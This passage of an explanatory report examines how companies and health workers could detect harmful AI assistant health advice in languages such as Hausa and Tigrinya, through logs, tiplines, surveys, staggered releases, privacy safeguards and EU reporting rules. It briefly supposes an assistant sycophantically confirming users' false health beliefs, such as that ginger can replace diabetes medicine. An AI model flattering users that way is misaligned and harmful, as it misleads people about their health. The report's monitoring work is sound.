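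Anthropic did not report results by language, and the sample was too small to do so for most languages. If 0.1% of the health conversations were in Hausa (an invented share), the sample would include about ten of them.

Selecting conversations by language first would make the search for health conversations manageable. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care. If 5% of Hausa conversations were also about health care, a company would need to search about 22,800 of them to find 1,140 about health. Without selecting by language, it would have to search about 22.8 million conversations.

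Selecting conversations by language is harder when people switch between languages. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), students in Curaçao and Aruba talked to a chatbot that opened in English. The share of their messages in Papiamento (the islands' main local language) or Spanish rose from 15% to 24% when the subject changed from university life to local food and traditions. They usually switched between messages rather than within one. A system that labels a conversation by its first message would miss some relevant conversations, perhaps especially those about home remedies. The company should select any conversation with at least one message in the language.

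Companies can also use logs to find what a detector misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was and compared the scores with the detectors' flags. The detectors often missed translations of sexually explicit material, for example. A company could make the same comparison in each language, but a model that handles Hausa poorly might miss the same conversations as the detector. Native speakers would need to check some of the conversations that neither the model nor the detector identified as concerning.

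### Tiplines, health workers and incident databases

Tiplines can pick up a new rumor within hours. Meta lists fact-checkers in nearly 50 countries who take questions through WhatsApp. One PesaCheck number serves Burundi, Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. The list doesn't include languages, so an Amharic speaker can't tell from it whether anyone at that number reads Amharic. Eritrea, where many people speak Tigrinya, is not on the list.

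Tiplines depend on people doubting what they read, so they are poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Suppose an assistant confirms a false belief held by 1,000 people. If 2% of them later doubt it and one in ten of those contacts a tipline, the fact-checkers will get two messages. They might not learn that an assistant was involved unless they ask where the claim came from, and many have little money for extra work.

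Health workers see people who became ill but never doubted an assistant's answer. A nurse could ask every diabetes patient who has stopped taking medicine why they stopped. If 30 patients had stopped and eight mentioned an assistant, the clinic would have eight cases to investigate. It would not know how many other patients an assistant had persuaded to keep taking their medicine, so it could not judge the assistant's overall effect from these cases.

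Some patients will be too embarrassed to answer, and others will never reach a clinic. Reporting also has to be quick, and the people who do it have to be paid. The nurse-midwives who supported ASHABot without pay ignored most of the questions it sent them.

Incident databases collect reports of harm, often from news stories. One well-documented case can reveal a failure that no audit tested for, and the developer can then check whether it happens to other people. But newspapers are less likely to report an injury in a Tigrayan village than one in London, so a lack of cases in Tigrinya would be very weak evidence of safety. A database should accept voice messages in local languages and store the original conversation, the date and the model's name. Without these details, the developer may not be able to reproduce the assistant's answer.

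### Surveys of belief and behavior

Surveys can reach people who neither doubted an answer nor became ill. Interviewers might ask a random sample of Hausa speakers whether ginger can replace diabetes medicine, where they get health advice and whether they have missed any doses. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the false belief that ginger can replace the medicine would take about 1,090 people in each round. The survey would need more people if interviewers visited only a few villages, because neighbors often share beliefs.

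Surveys are slow, and people may not remember or admit what they did. Pharmacy records could show whether fewer people collected their medicine. Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews with users to find out what they do after receiving guidance from Claude. These would be quicker than a full survey, but they would leave out people who don't use the assistant, so they could not show whether its users were better informed than everyone else.

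### How to tell whether the assistant caused the harm

If a survey finds that more people believe in a ginger cure, the cause could be a radio program, a popular video or an assistant. A staggered release can help distinguish the assistant's effect from the others. Suppose a health ministry introduces its assistant in randomly chosen districts first, and surveys people in all districts before and after that release. The table shows invented figures for the percentage who believe the false claim.

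| Districts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| Still waiting for it | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

The belief rose by seven points in districts that had the assistant (first row) and by five points in districts still waiting for it, so the estimated effect is two points. The ministry would need to include many districts, because one local radio program could easily cause a difference that small. If people forwarded the assistant's answers to relatives in waiting districts, the estimate would be too low.

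People can already use ChatGPT in most places, so researchers can't stagger its release, but OpenAI could stagger an update. It already tests new versions on a small number of users, comparing ratings and usage. Two weeks later, it could also ask those users, and people still using the old version, some factual health questions. Staggering the update would be ethical only while OpenAI did not know which version was safer. Once it knew that the update corrected a dangerous error, it should release it to everyone.

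Outside researchers can run a randomized trial that offers some people free access to an assistant. Some people who get the offer won't use it, and some who don't get it will use an assistant anyway. If the offer increases the share of people using the assistant by 40 percentage points and reduces a false belief by two points across the whole group, the estimated reduction among the additional users is 2 ÷ 0.4, or five points. The offer should cover only the assistant, because free internet data would also let people watch more videos about ginger, which could affect their beliefs too.

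Comparing dates gives weaker evidence but requires far fewer resources. If monthly audits show that an assistant corrected the ginger claim until May, and the rumor was already common in April, the assistant did not start it. If a strange dose appears in the assistant's answers before it appears in tipline messages, the assistant may be the source, although the assistant and the people sending the messages could both have got it from the same website.

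Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from conversation logs alone whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude.

### Privacy in small communities

Removing names may not protect someone who speaks a language with only a few thousand speakers. If a report says that a teacher who speaks the language asked about HIV treatment, neighbors may recognize the teacher. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat information that could identify a 100-person village as private, and Clio does not support analysis by location.

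These protections make small languages harder to monitor. Clio's minimum group size could remove all the conversations about diabetes in a rare language, even if many of the answers were wrong. Anthropic can turn off this limit when it investigates violations of its rules, and only a few staff have access. A company could do something similar to look for health errors, and publish results only after combining data from several months or related languages.

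A report can also harm a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Publishing that speakers of one language ask unusually often about HIV could increase stigma against them. Before publishing, the company could ask local health workers whether a finding would help people or mainly embarrass them.

The people best able to grade an answer may know the person who asked the question. Companies could send conversations to graders from another region, but those graders might not understand the local name for an illness. Invented questions that resemble real ones would avoid both problems but would miss some of what people actually write.

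### Payment of local reviewers

People's time costs far more than the software. If three native speakers each graded the same 1,140 conversations and spent two minutes on each, the grading would take 114 hours in total. At a hypothetical rate of $15 an hour, it would cost $1,710 per language, or about $51,000 for 30 languages. This would be a small expense for a large AI company but could be too much for a local charity.

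Azime and colleagues had three native speakers label each of their African safety prompts and paid these reviewers more than the average daily wage in their countries. Because some of the prompts were upsetting, the reviewers also had safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. Reviewers of health answers need medical training too. The average wage may be too low to attract doctors or nurses, and less qualified reviewers could lower the measured harm rate by missing more errors.

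### What the law requires

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large online platforms to report how many people moderate content in each applicable official language of the member states. Platforms must also report these moderators' qualifications and language knowledge, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, cites TikTok's figures of 38 moderators for Bulgarian and 29 for Croatian.

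Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms and search engines must publish transparency reports on content moderation twice a year, and most other services once, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, and the Commission's new machine-readable templates make it easier to compare companies. Checkstep, a moderation software company, advises also reporting the accuracy of automated decisions by language. That would be more informative than the number of moderators, who may be too few or too busy to catch much.

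The rule does little for speakers of Amharic, Hausa or Tigrinya, because none of these is an official EU language. The same is true of Arabic, one of the most widely used languages on ChatGPT.

Article 42 does not require the same of assistants. It covers content moderation on very large platforms and does not require companies to report error rates in the answers an assistant writes in a private chat. Even if regulators classified an assistant as a very large search engine, the article as worded requires only platforms to count moderators by language. Other laws may require AI companies to assess risks or report serious incidents, but neither duty would necessarily reveal how an assistant performs in each language.

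Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require results by language in the risk assessments that platforms already carry out under EU and British law. A similar rule for assistants could require companies to report the number of health answers graded in each language, the share that were harmful and the share of harmful answers that the detector caught. The rule would also have to limit how far companies can combine results across languages to protect privacy, because a single figure for all African languages could hide poor results in Hausa.
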